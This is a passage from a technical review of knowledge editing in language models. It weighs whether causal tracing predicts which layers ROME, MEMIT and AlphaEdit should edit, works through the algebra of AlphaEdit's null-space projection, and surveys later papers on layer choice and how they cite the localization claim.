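The result held under many changes to the experiment. On zsRE, an older question-answering benchmark, the layer explained 79.5% of the variance in rewrite score and tracing explained 4.2%. In GPT-2 XL, where Hase and colleagues edited 14 of the 48 layers, adding tracing to the layer raised the variance explained for ROME from 69.8% to 69.9%. Measuring the trace only at the last subject token, where ROME makes its edit, did not produce a positive correlation at any layer. A different localization method, which sets clean MLP outputs to zero and measures how much of the answer's probability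 is lost, did not produce one either.

Perhaps most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of what the model stored. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts with the most concentrated traces, in which at most three layers besides the peak had at least half its effect. For these facts, the layer alone explained 92.7% of the variance, and adding tracing raised this to 92.9%.

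### How averages can agree when individual facts do not

These results are compatible with the averages in the ROME paper, as the following invented numbers for two layers and four facts show.

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Fact 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A: tracing effect | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Layer A: edit success | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Layer B: tracing effect | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
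| Layer B: edit success | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |

Within each layer, the correlation between the strength of a fact's trace and the success of its edit is exactly zero. At layer A, the two facts with a strong trace score 0.99 and 0.95, and so do the two with a weaker trace. Tracing looks like a good guide in the last column because layer A has both the larger average effect and the better edits. Every fact scores 0.27 higher when edited at layer A, whatever its own trace looks like, so a researcher who knows this can edit there every time and skip the tracing.

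In the invented data, with the two layers pooled, the tracing effect alone explains about 78% of the variance in edit success, compared with 1.6% in GPT-J. The difference probably has two causes. First, ROME's rewrite score in GPT-J is almost the same at every tested layer except the last, so the layer averages contain little variation for tracing to predict. Second, traces may vary so much from fact to fact that they hide any relationship between tracing and edit success. The averages in the ROME paper came from GPT-2 XL, used different measures (generalization and specificity), and compared tokens as well as layers.

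### Editing problems that resemble tracing

Tracing tests for the true answer on a prompt with a noised subject, whereas an ordinary edit inserts a false answer on a clean prompt. Hase and colleagues suspected that these differences might obscure a real connection, so they designed four other editing problems, some of them closer to tracing. They compared ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of either one layer or five with a cap on the weight changes. The table gives the variance in rewrite score explained by the layer alone and by the layer and tracing together.

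| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME | Fine-tuning, five layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the usual task) | Make a false answer likely | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Tracing Reversal | Make the model give the answer it gives when the subject is noised | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Fact Erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Fact Amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
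| Fact Forcing | Make the true answer likely although the subject is noised | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

Tracing added almost nothing for any of the four methods on Fact Erasure. This is the problem where one would most expect tracing to help, since deleting something seems to require knowing where it is.

Tracing helped most with Fact Forcing, which uses the same noised input as causal tracing and also aims to restore the true answer. With fine-tuning, tracing added 2.7 percentage points when the edit changed one layer and 3.2 when it changed five. The noise seems to be responsible, because tracing added only about 1 point in Fact Amplification, which also raises the probability of the true answer but uses a clean prompt. However, nobody needs to make a model answer correctly when the subject's name is noised, and with ROME the gain in Fact Forcing was just 0.3 points. Even for Fact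 Forcing, Hase and colleagues advise ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

### Was there anything left to predict?

ROME's average rewrite score in GPT-J was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. When nearly all edits succeed, no measurement can predict much about which ones will, so a critic could say the test was bound to come out negative.

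The layer's figure of 94.7% is also high mainly because edits at layer 28 fail. The published regression errors imply that the rewrite score has a standard deviation of about 0.32 over all facts and layers. If edits at layer 28 scored close to 0 and all the others about 0.98, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.31 to 0.32. The failure has nothing to do with where GPT-J stores facts. Layer 28 is the last layer, so no attention follows it to carry the new value from the subject to the end of the prompt.

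The critic is right about the rewrite score, but the layer leaves more variance unexplained in the other measures, and tracing explains little of it. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. For ROME, the layer explained 27.9% of its variance, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%. For the neighborhood score, which measures how little the edit disturbs answers about similar subjects, the figures were 1.1% and 1.5%.

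A small $R^2$ would mean little if these scores hardly varied either, but at least one of the two varied enough that tracing could have helped predict it. When the regression uses only the layer, its typical error is 0.133 for the overall score, which is the plain average of all three scores, and 0.073 for the rewrite score. The rewrite score makes up a third of the average, so it can contribute only about 0.024 to the overall score's error. Most of that error must therefore come from paraphrases and neighboring subjects. If anything, tracing was related to the overall score in the wrong direction, since Hase and colleagues report that at most layers the overall score tended to be somewhat lower where the tracing effect was higher.

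The other editing methods also leave more variance for tracing to explain. With MEMIT, the choice of layer explained 67.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to 67.8%. With fine-tuning at one layer, the figures were 75.6% and 75.8%.

Another weakness is that the tracing effect is a share of the lost probability, so it becomes erratic when the model gave the true answer little probability in the first place. Erratic measurements push any correlation toward zero. For Fact Erasure, Hase and colleagues dropped the quarter of facts whose true answer had a probability below 2%, which reduced the sample from 652 to 489. GPT-J "knew" these facts by the 36-token criterion but would hardly ever state the answer as the next word. However, Fact Erasure gave the same negative result without them, and so did the analysis at layer 6 with the unscaled tracing effect,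 which involves no division.

### If any middle layer can hold a fact

Meng and colleagues could also answer that they never claimed a match for individual facts. If any middle MLP layer can hold any fact, as they conjectured, the negative result is roughly what their account predicts.

If all the middle layers are equally good places to write, as this defense holds, then tracing a fact doesn't help us choose where to edit it, and the averaged traces justify at most a broad region. Edits also worked over a broader region than the conjecture requires, at least by the rewrite score, which stayed above 96% even outside the middle layers, at layers 1 and 25 of 28. Which layers are best depends on what we want the edit to do. Later layers were usually better by Hase and colleagues' automatic measure of essence drift (the change in how the model describes the subject in general), contrary to the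 trend for the other scores.

Their explanation is close to the conjecture: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that the model builds up over five or ten other layers. An edit at layer 5 would then have to outweigh whatever the later layers add about Seattle, or change their input so that they stop adding it. They admit this would be surprising, because other experiments found that swapping a transformer's layers does great damage, which suggests that it matters where information enters. Meng and colleagues had based their conjecture on evidence that the order of layers matters little. The editing results do not settle this disagreement about how much layer order matters.

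### Different questions for tracing and editing

In Hase and colleagues' view, where the model carries information about a fact and where an edit works best are different questions, so causal tracing results can be correct even though they don't help in choosing a layer to edit.

But if causal tracing and editing answer different questions, ROME's success cannot confirm the tracing results either. Hase and colleagues accept this, and note that it also applies to many earlier studies that located a behavior in a network and then checked the location by intervening there. Such a check does not show that the location was necessary, that it was the best one, or that edits work better where localization is stronger. Wang and Veitch later encountered the same problem with attention heads.

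This interpretation is sensible, but a missing correlation does not prove it. The same result would appear if tracing and editing concerned the same thing but tracing measured it badly. Causal tracing and the zeroing method agree, which makes this less likely but does not exclude it, since both methods interfere with MLP outputs and could share a fault. The distinction does not matter to someone choosing a layer, because the trace is unhelpful in either case. It does matter for the localization claim, which has lost some of its support if tracing and editing concern different things, and its main evidence if tracing is a poor measure.

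Hase and colleagues credit tracing with one practical success, the choice of the last subject token. They add in a footnote that the evidence for this is also a comparison of averages, and that a test on individual facts would be stronger.

### How edits could work at the wrong layer

Edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little effect. Makelov and colleagues attribute this to dormant pathways, as in the earlier example with two hidden units. The general version of that example shows what must be true for this explanation to hold.

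Let $W$ be the output matrix of an MLP layer, and let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the hidden activations for two prompts, one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. Take two perpendicular directions of length one. Along the first, $u$, the two prompts differ, but $W$ ignores it, so $Wu = 0$. Along the second, $d$, the prompts are the same, but a change would affect the model's output. Now patch the Colosseum prompt along the mixed direction $v = (u + d)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds $(v^T x_A - v^T x_B)\,v$ to $x_B$. The prompts agree along $d$, so only $u$ contributes to the number in brackets, and $W$ removes $u$ from the result, which leaves

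$$W x_B^{\text{patched}} = W x_B + \tfrac{1}{2}\, u^T (x_A - x_B)\; W d$$

The direction $u$ determines how large the change is, and $d$ determines what the change does. The model used neither to tell the two landmarks apart.

A weight change can have the same effect. For a prompt with key $k$, adding a rank-one matrix $\delta q^T$ with $q^T k = 1$ changes the layer's output by exactly $\delta$. If we set $\delta$ to the last term above, the edited weights reproduce the patch for that prompt. ROME's update also has this form, and it needs a key that distinguishes the subject from other subjects and a value that moves the later layers toward the new answer. Most MLP layers that run after the model has read the name could plausibly supply both, whether or not they stored the old fact.

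This fits the pattern in GPT-J, where ROME worked at every tested layer from 1 to 25 and failed only where the new value had no route to the end of the prompt. But the argument shows only that an edit *can* work through a dormant pathway, not that most ROME edits do. It doesn't explain why the regressions found no sign of an advantage at layers that supply "Seattle". Editing such a layer also removes its contribution, so ROME should work at least slightly better there. Perhaps ROME's search for the new value is powerful enough to make up for whatever the other layers add.

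*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) argues that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because it can include even intuitive and desirable explanations. It also argues that the illusions found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. If these arguments are right, patching along a direction is more trustworthy than the example suggests. The point about editing still holds, because ROME's formula works for any matrix $W$, regardless of what counts as an illusion.

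*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents a graphical tool for trying out editing methods and inspecting the model layer by layer. At each layer, the tool converts the running state into a ranking of possible next words. In a small demonstration, Benz and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". The first sign of South Africa among the top ten words was "Cape" at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 to change the answer to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. Benz and colleagues reason that if the edit had really updated the stored birthplace, the new answer would have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. Another possibility is that ROME writes a stronger signal, which would become visible earlier on any route. The causal trace for this fact pointed to layer 7, and they report that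 editing there gave similar results.

### Reworded prompts

Benz and colleagues used the same tool to trace two facts in GPT-2 XL with several wordings, each of which the model completed correctly.

| Prompt | Layer indicated by the trace |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |
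| "The Space Needle is located in downtown" | 18 |
| "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" | 14 |

The first and third prompts about the Eiffel Tower begin with the same three words, so the model's states at those words are the same in both. If the traces peaked at the subject, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 would have to come from how the rest of the prompt uses the information or from random variation in the noise, not from the model looking up the Eiffel Tower in a different place.

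This could help explain the negative result for paraphrases. Hase and colleagues traced a single wording of each fact, but a good edit has to work for every wording. If the traced layer depends partly on the wording and not only on the fact, we should not expect it to predict how well an edit carries over to other wordings. The evidence is thin, though. Benz and colleagues report similar patterns for further facts but give no statistics, and they say the variability needs thorough investigation before anyone draws firm conclusions. The layers also tended to fall in the same general region of the model, so the demonstration counts against using tracing to pick out a single layer, but not against the broad pattern.

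### Masked diffusion models

Hase and colleagues were cautious about how far their result extends. They tested two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts about a fixed set of relations, and they edited only MLP layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared tracing with editing in a different kind of model. A masked diffusion model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right, and each token can attend to the text on both sides of it. The reasons for editing at the last subject token in ROME relied on left-to-right reading, so it was unclear whether the same location would matter here.

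In the two main models, LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), tracing again pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one that sets MLP outputs to zero, agreed closely with the traces. The peaks were weaker than in comparable left-to-right models, even for facts that both kinds of model gave about the same probability.

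Park and Jo then ran a layer sweep, using an adapted version of MEMIT to edit 500 CounterFact records in one batch within a four-layer window that they moved through the model. For each window, they measured efficacy, the share of prompts for which the model wrote the new answer. Across windows, the rank correlation between efficacy and tracing effect was 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream.

The LLaDA result compares layer averages, so it does not rebut Hase and colleagues. The traces and the edits came from different sets of facts, which made a fact-by-fact comparison impossible. A correlation of 0.98 between layer averages is compatible with no correlation within a layer, as in the invented table above. The Dream result is more damaging to the case for tracing as a predictor, because it shows that even the averages can diverge. In Dream, the tracing effect fell after the early-to-middle layers,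 while editing continued to work well over a much wider range. Part of the low figure may come from having to rank many windows with nearly the same efficacy, but this is also a practical problem, because tracing then singles out some layers when edits work about equally well in many others.

As with the 74 concentrated facts in GPT-J, sharper traces did not match editing results better. Dream's traces had stronger peaks than LLaDA's but were a worse guide to where edits would work.

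The choice of token held up better. In three further diffusion models, ranging from 355 million to about 8 billion parameters, the last subject token was always the best place to edit. But in the smallest, DiffuGPT-m, the trace was strongest at the *first* subject token, where editing succeeded for 62% of facts, compared with 91% at the last subject token. Park and Jo conclude that the peak of a trace may not be the best place to edit, and that tracing and editing results agree only on a broader region, the early layers within the subject's name. To set the final edit layers of their main models, they tried every window of four layers on 500 facts and kept the one with the best combined ranking for efficacy and generalization, rather than using the traces.

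## Editing as a performance task

When researchers judge editing by scores alone, they go from trying to make one clean edit to trying to make thousands, often one after another, with as little damage as possible. They treat the choice of layer as a setting to tune, like a learning rate.

### From one fact to thousands

In the MEMIT paper, Meng and colleagues set a performance goal for editing by asking how many memories one can add to a network by changing its weights. They give practical reasons for wanting to add many, such as keeping a search model up to date with the news or teaching a model about a company's products. The largest earlier test they cite involved 75 edits. As a demonstration, they inserted the results of the November 2022 US elections into GPT-J, with 100% efficacy and 94% generalization.

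The main test in "Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" inserted 10,000 CounterFact records into GPT-J. MEMIT reached 98.9% efficacy, 88.6% generalization and 73.7% specificity, while the unedited model's specificity was 83.5%. ROME scored 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2% on the same three measures, no better than random guessing between the two answers in each test.

The comparison is uneven because MEMIT inserted all 10,000 facts in a single batch, while ROME had to make its edits in sequence. New facts arrive over time, so a practical method must also handle sequential edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) applied MEMIT to GPT-J one fact at a time, using 2,000 CounterFact records. Answers about neighboring subjects got steadily worse as the edits accumulated, although MEMIT's later edits undid only about a third as many earlier ones as ROME's did.

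MEMIT still used tracing to choose which layers to edit. Meng and colleagues repeated the ROME paper's freezing experiment on GPT-J and picked layers 3 to 8, where freezing the MLP outputs most reduced the effect of a restored state. They then tested this choice by editing five sets of layers, four inside the traced region and one among the late layers. Editing the late layers worked considerably worse, which they interpreted as confirming the importance of the causal analysis.

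This is a weak test of tracing because it includes only one region outside the traced one, and that region is a poor place to write on almost any account, since a new value arrives there too late. The result shows that tracing kept MEMIT away from a bad region, but not that layers 3 to 8 are better than, say, layers 9 to 14.

### How AlphaEdit protects old facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) designed *AlphaEdit* to make long sequences of edits safe. It changes one step of MEMIT, the weight-update formula, and they describe the change as a single added line of code.

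Let $W$ be the MLP matrix to edit and $\Delta$ the change to it. The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the keys and values of the new facts, and those of $K_0$ and $V_0$ belong to the facts we want to preserve. An edit can go wrong in two ways:

$$e_1 = \lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 \qquad\quad e_0 = \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

The first is the error on the new facts and the second is the error on the preserved ones. The preserved values are the matrix's current outputs, so $WK_0 = V_0$ and the second error reduces to $\lVert \Delta K_0 \rVert^2$. If we write $R = V_1 - WK_1$ for the change we want in the outputs, the first error becomes $\lVert \Delta K_1 - R \rVert^2$.

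MEMIT minimizes the sum of the two errors. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(\Delta K_1 - R)K_1^T + \Delta K_0K_0^T = 0$, and therefore

$$\Delta_{\text{MEMIT}} = RK_1^T\,(K_0K_0^T + K_1K_1^T)^{-1}$$

MEMIT estimates $K_0K_0^T$ from sample text and multiplies it by a factor $\lambda$, which the experimenter tunes. Raising $\lambda$ preserves old behavior better but makes inserting new facts less effective. In Meng and colleagues' tests, the combined score was highest when $\lambda$ was around 10,000.

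AlphaEdit removes the competition by allowing only changes that leave $e_0$ at zero. A change does this if $\Delta K_0 = 0$, which means that it acts only along directions that no preserved key uses. These directions form the null space of $K_0$. Fang and colleagues compute it in three steps:

1. They form $K_0K_0^T$, which has the same null space as $K_0$ but is much smaller, since $K_0$ has 100,000 columns.
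2. They find its eigenvectors and keep those with an eigenvalue of zero, as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$. No eigenvalue in a real model is exactly zero, so they keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is at most $10^{-2}$.
3. They form the projection matrix $P = \hat U \hat U^T$. For any $\Delta$, the projected change satisfies $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, and so $(W + \Delta P)K_0 = V_0$.

With the old facts protected, the term $e_0$ can go. Fang and colleagues replace it with a penalty on the size of the change and another that protects the facts inserted by earlier edits, whose keys are the columns of $K_p$:

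$$\lVert (W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P \rVert^2 + \lVert \Delta P K_p \rVert^2$$

Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so $P^2 = P$. Using this and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$(\Delta P K_1 - R)K_1^TP + \Delta P + \Delta P K_pK_p^TP = 0$$

Collecting the terms in $\Delta P$ on one side yields the update that AlphaEdit adds to the weights:

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^TP\,(K_pK_p^TP + K_1K_1^TP + I)^{-1}$$

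The identity matrix $I$ comes from the penalty on size. The projection $P$ depends only on the preserved keys, so it can be computed once and reused for every later edit.

### A case with two keys

Suppose the model has one preserved key, $(1,0)$, and we want to insert a fact with the key $(1,1)$. There are no earlier edits. Then

$$K_0K_0^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

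The preserved key occupies the first axis, which leaves the second axis free. The remaining pieces are $K_1^TP = (0, 1)$ and

$$K_1K_1^TP + I = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = R\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} = R\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the preserved key the output changes by $0$. For the new key it changes by $\tfrac12 R$, half of what we wanted.

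In the earlier ROME example, $W$ returned $(2,1)$ for the key $(1,1)$, and the target output was $(0,3)$. The AlphaEdit update moves the output to $(1,2)$, halfway to the target. It leaves the output for $(1,0)$ at $(2,0)$, whereas the ROME edit with $C$ set to the identity moved it to $(1,1)$.

The penalty on size causes the missing half. With one new key and no earlier edits, the edit achieves a fraction $p/(1+p)$ of the wanted change, where $p$ is the squared length of the part of the key that lies in the null space. Here $p = 1$. A key of $(1,3)$ would have $p = 9$ and get 90% of the change. Like MEMIT, AlphaEdit edits several layers in turn and recomputes the remaining difference each time, so later layers can make up part of a shortfall.

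This case does not show why AlphaEdit should do better than MEMIT, because MEMIT's formula gives $R\,(0\ \ 1)$ for the same two keys, which makes the whole change and also leaves $(1,0)$ untouched. The formulas differ more when the new key lies almost along the protected axis, as $(1, 0.1)$ does. MEMIT's formula then gives $R\,(0\ \ 10)$, which still makes the whole change but shifts the output for an unrelated key $(0,1)$ by ten times $R$. AlphaEdit's formula gives about $R\,(0\ \ 0.1)$, which shifts that output by about a tenth of $R$ but makes only 1% of the wanted change.

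In this example, the penalty on size limits the damage and the projection contributes nothing, because without the penalty AlphaEdit would make the same large change as MEMIT. Real keys have thousands of dimensions and may behave differently. Researchers have begun to study this in real models. *FisherEdit* (2026) uses ablations, changing one part of a method at a time, to separate the effects of the projection, the penalty's strength and the eigenvalue threshold.

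### Scores after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues edited 2,000 facts in 20 consecutive batches of 100. The table gives their CounterFact results for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3 model.

| | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

MEMIT's scores here are not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. AlphaEdit also kept LLaMA3's scores on six general language tasks at their original level through 3,000 edits, while models edited with the other methods had lost most of their ability on these tasks after 2,000 edits.

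AlphaEdit's advantage was largest in LLaMA3, though. In GPT-J, MEMIT already had 98.6% efficacy after the same 2,000 edits, and AlphaEdit reached 99.8%. The gain there was mostly in specificity, which rose from 63.6% to 75.5%. In GPT-2 XL, efficacy rose from 94.7% to 99.5%.

LLaMA3's specificity, its preference for the right answer about neighboring subjects, fell by more than 21 percentage points, even though the algebra implies that preserved facts do not change at all. The proof covers only the keys in $K_0$, which come from a sample of Wikipedia text, and a neighboring subject may have a key that the sample does not represent. As *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out, the guarantee also requires an exact null space, and a projection estimated from a finite sample is only approximate. Each edit therefore alters old facts to some degree. At 10,000 edits, the *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*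 (2026) reports a gradual decline in general abilities, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports a collapse in LLaMA3.

The protection also depends on the eigenvalue threshold and the text used to estimate the preserved keys. *Moir* (2026) tunes the threshold separately for each model and compares two sources of text. The choice of text made little difference in Llama3 and OLMo2. In Qwen3, WikiText reduced scores on a mathematics test and a programming test almost to zero, while the paper's own text collection kept them close to those of the unedited model.

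### What AlphaEdit assumes about the model

Most of AlphaEdit would work even if the localization claim were false. It takes its keys, values and least-squares algebra from the view of an MLP matrix as a linear memory. Even this view assumes little, because $WK_0 = V_0$ holds for any matrix $W$ when $V_0$ is defined as its output. The projection preserves those outputs whether or not they encode facts. The memory view is needed only to interpret the result, because it gives a reason to think that preserving the outputs for these keys preserves the model's knowledge.

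As in ROME, the search for the new values does not use information about where the old answer came from. Causal tracing is relevant only to the choice of layers. Fang and colleagues describe it as the first step of the method and call the layers it finds "influential". For GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, however, they take their configurations from the MEMIT paper, editing layers 13 to 17 in GPT-2 XL and 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For LLaMA3 they edit layers 4 to 8. If they had chosen layers 20 to 24, they could have collected the keys there, computed $P$ by the same three steps and obtained the same guarantee, though the edits might have scored worse. The paper lists the work of Hase and colleagues among studies that the key-value view inspired.

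The experimental details list the layers alongside the number of optimization steps and the learning rate. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) explicitly treats the layers as a hyperparameter, a setting that the experimenter fixes in advance, usually by trying several values. It adopts the MEMIT paper's "optimal editing hyper-parameters" for GPT-J, and the first one it lists is the set of layers, 3 to 8. If the choice of layer is a hyperparameter, the natural question is how to find a good one without much computation.

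### Finding a good layer

In *Golden Layers*, Datta and colleagues define a golden layer as a fixed layer at which editing all the facts in a test set works about as well as editing each fact at its own best layer. They looked for such layers in GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, using the zsRE, CounterFact, WikiBio, WikiCounterfact and WikiRecent datasets.

Their main measure is rewrite accuracy. They feed the edited model the new answer one token at a time and count the share of tokens that the model would have chosen itself. This differs from Hase and colleagues' rewrite score, which uses probabilities.

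How often golden layers exist depends on how strictly one interprets "similar". In 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, the fixed layer did not differ significantly from the best layer for each fact. In the other 10 the difference was significant but usually small, and most fixed layers had a rewrite accuracy above 0.95. The comparison also favors the individual layers, because picking the best result for each fact afterward from many layers, such as the 48 in GPT-2 XL, benefits from luck as well as from real differences between facts.

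Trying every layer takes time, so Datta and colleagues propose a shortcut, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA). It needs a small set of sample edits, about a tenth of each dataset, and performs none of them. For each sample and each layer $L$, it computes two gradients with respect to that layer's weights. The gradient $g_L$ shows how the loss on the old answer would respond to small weight changes, and $g'_L$ does the same for the new answer. The score of a layer is the sum of the products over all samples:

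$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^T\, g'_{L,i}$$

LGA excludes layers with extreme values, then picks the layer with the highest score. The dot product is large when both gradients are large and point in similar directions. For example, it is 4 for $g = (2,1)$ and $g' = (1,2)$, but 0 for $g = (3,0)$ and $g' = (0,3)$, which are longer but perpendicular.

Datta and colleagues justify the score with a bound. To a first approximation, lowering the loss on the new answer by $\delta$ requires moving the weights of layer $L$ by at least $\delta / \lVert g'_L \rVert$. Since $\phi_L \le \lVert g_L \rVert \, \lVert g'_L \rVert$ for a single edit, a high score guarantees that $g'_L$ is not too small. A fairly small change to the weights is then enough, and smaller changes should do less damage elsewhere.

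But if the only aim were small changes, one could simply choose the layer with the largest $g'_L$ and ignore the old answer. Datta and colleagues tried this on WikiBio, a dataset of biographies. The simpler rule gave the same results as LGA in LLaMA2 and Gemma3, but in GPT-2 XL its rewrite accuracy was 0.406, compared with 0.748 for LGA. The old answer's gradient evidently helps there, and the bound does not explain why. Their other argument comes from research on memorization, which found that fine-tuning the weights with high gradients for a memorized text can make a model forget it.

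### Gradients, tracing and exhaustive search

Layer choice mattered most on WikiBio. The table shows rewrite accuracy on WikiBio for different ways of choosing the layer, all using the same variant of ROME.

| How the layer was chosen | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | 0.689 | 0.882 | 0.682 |
| LGA | 0.748 | 0.956 | 0.812 |
| Best fixed layer, by trying all of them on the test facts | 0.826 | 0.991 | 0.854 |
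| Best layer for each fact | 0.890 | 1.000 | 0.930 |

The gap between the first and third rows, 0.689 against 0.826 in GPT-2 XL and 0.682 against 0.854 in Gemma3, shows how much an editor loses by relying on the trace to choose the layer. This gap overstates what anyone could gain in practice, because the third row uses the test facts to choose the layer. LGA doesn't use those facts, and it recovers less than half of the gap in GPT-2 XL and about three quarters in Gemma3.

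A layer sweep on the sample edits could do even better. In GPT-2 XL, trying every layer on about 30 WikiBio records selected layer 19, which was also the best layer on the test facts. But LGA ran roughly 30 to 60 times faster than a full sweep. Tracing was sometimes about as slow as the sweep, especially on WikiBio, so an editor with enough time to trace these facts often has enough time to try every layer instead.

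Tracing did respectably elsewhere. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, editing the traced layer gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.942, and editing LGA's layer gave 0.959. Datta and colleagues also compared both methods with the average of three randomly chosen layers per model on zsRE. Tracing scored better overall than the random layers in all three models. Its rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 0.967, against 0.854 for the random layers, but in LLaMA2 it was 0.959 against 0.958, so tracing had almost no advantage there by this measure. Tracing is therefore a usable rough guide to a good region to edit in some models, which is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that it gives almost no information about individual facts.

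Most of these tests involved one edit at a time, and the best layer for a single edit may not be the best for a sequence. In a small test with ten edits in a row, LGA's layers did better on average than the traced layers, but on zsRE in Gemma3 their rewrite accuracy was 0.489, compared with 0.650 for the traced layers.

### What one good layer implies about storage

Datta and colleagues suggest that golden layers show that "knowledge relevant for editing is not evenly distributed" across the model. Their results support this claim about editing, because some layers are better places to intervene than others, and which layers are better depends more on the model than on the fact. A layer chosen on one dataset usually worked on the others, with an average loss in rewrite accuracy of about 0.02, so an editor can choose a layer once and keep it.

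Finding a golden layer, a single layer that works for nearly every edit, does not show whether the facts are stored there. GPT-2 XL would have a golden layer if it stored nearly all its facts in layer 19, but also if the facts were scattered over 20 layers and layer 19 were simply a convenient place to make edits.

The LGA score does not support the storage account either. It is high at layers where one small change to the weights would make both the old and the new answer more likely, such as both "Seattle" and "Paris" for the Space Needle. If a layer held the information that decides between the two cities, we might expect the gradients for the two answers to conflict there and the score to be low.

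The best layer also changes with the measure. For GPT-2 XL, the best layers by rewrite accuracy are between 15 and 19 on all five datasets, close to the peak of the averaged traces in the ROME paper. The best layer by locality, which measures whether answers to unrelated prompts stay the same, is the last one, layer 47, on all five. This is probably because edits at the last layer fail, as they did in GPT-J, and an edit with no effect leaves unrelated answers unchanged. On WikiBio, the best layer is 37 by the average of all the measures and 19 by rewrite accuracy. Someone tuning a method can choose between these layers by deciding which score matters most, but that decision doesn't affect where GPT-2 XL stores biographical facts.

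## How editing papers after 2023 cite and use the localization claim

Researchers who publish an editing method have to state which layers it changes, and they usually give a reason. Since 2023, those who give causal tracing as the reason have faced a published objection from Hase and colleagues, who found that tracing a fact gives almost no information about where to edit it.

Five papers serve here as examples of different ways to cite and use the localization claim. Two have already come up: Fang and colleagues' paper introducing AlphaEdit, and *Moir*, which changes the text from which AlphaEdit and MEMIT estimate what to preserve. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) edits mathematical and physical rules instead of single facts. *X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) corrects the errors of models that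 classify medical images, and *CounterMoral* (Ripa and Davies, 2026) edits moral judgments. The five papers are not a random sample, so they cannot show how common each practice is.

The table covers the four papers that present tracing as a way to choose layers. Ripa and Davies use a default layer instead of tracing.

| Paper | Claim about location | How the authors chose the layers | Cites Hase and colleagues? |
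|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Locate-then-edit methods pinpoint "the knowledge's storage location" | MEMIT's settings for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J; no stated source for LLaMA3 | Yes, as an example of work that edits MLP layers |
| *Moir* | Tracing identifies the MLP layers most critical for recalling facts | New traces, averaged for each model | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Different forms of a rule belong to different groups of layers | New traces, averaged for each model and form | No |
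| Liu and colleagues | Tracing finds the exact location of diagnostic knowledge | A new trace for each misclassified image | No |

Some of these papers move from a claim about recall to a claim about storage without further evidence. *Moir* introduces tracing as a way to find the layers "most critical for factual recall", then interprets the large effects in Qwen3 as a sign of "highly localized factual storage". Wang and colleagues first define a large effect as a strong causal contribution and later call the same results "storage patterns".

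### How AlphaEdit cites the negative result

Fang and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues once, when discussing the view that MLP matrices act as key-value memories. They write that this view "has inspired most model editing methods to modify the FFN layers" and cite three works in support, the first by Hase and colleagues. Hase and colleagues did edit MLP layers, so the citation is accurate, but it omits their findings.

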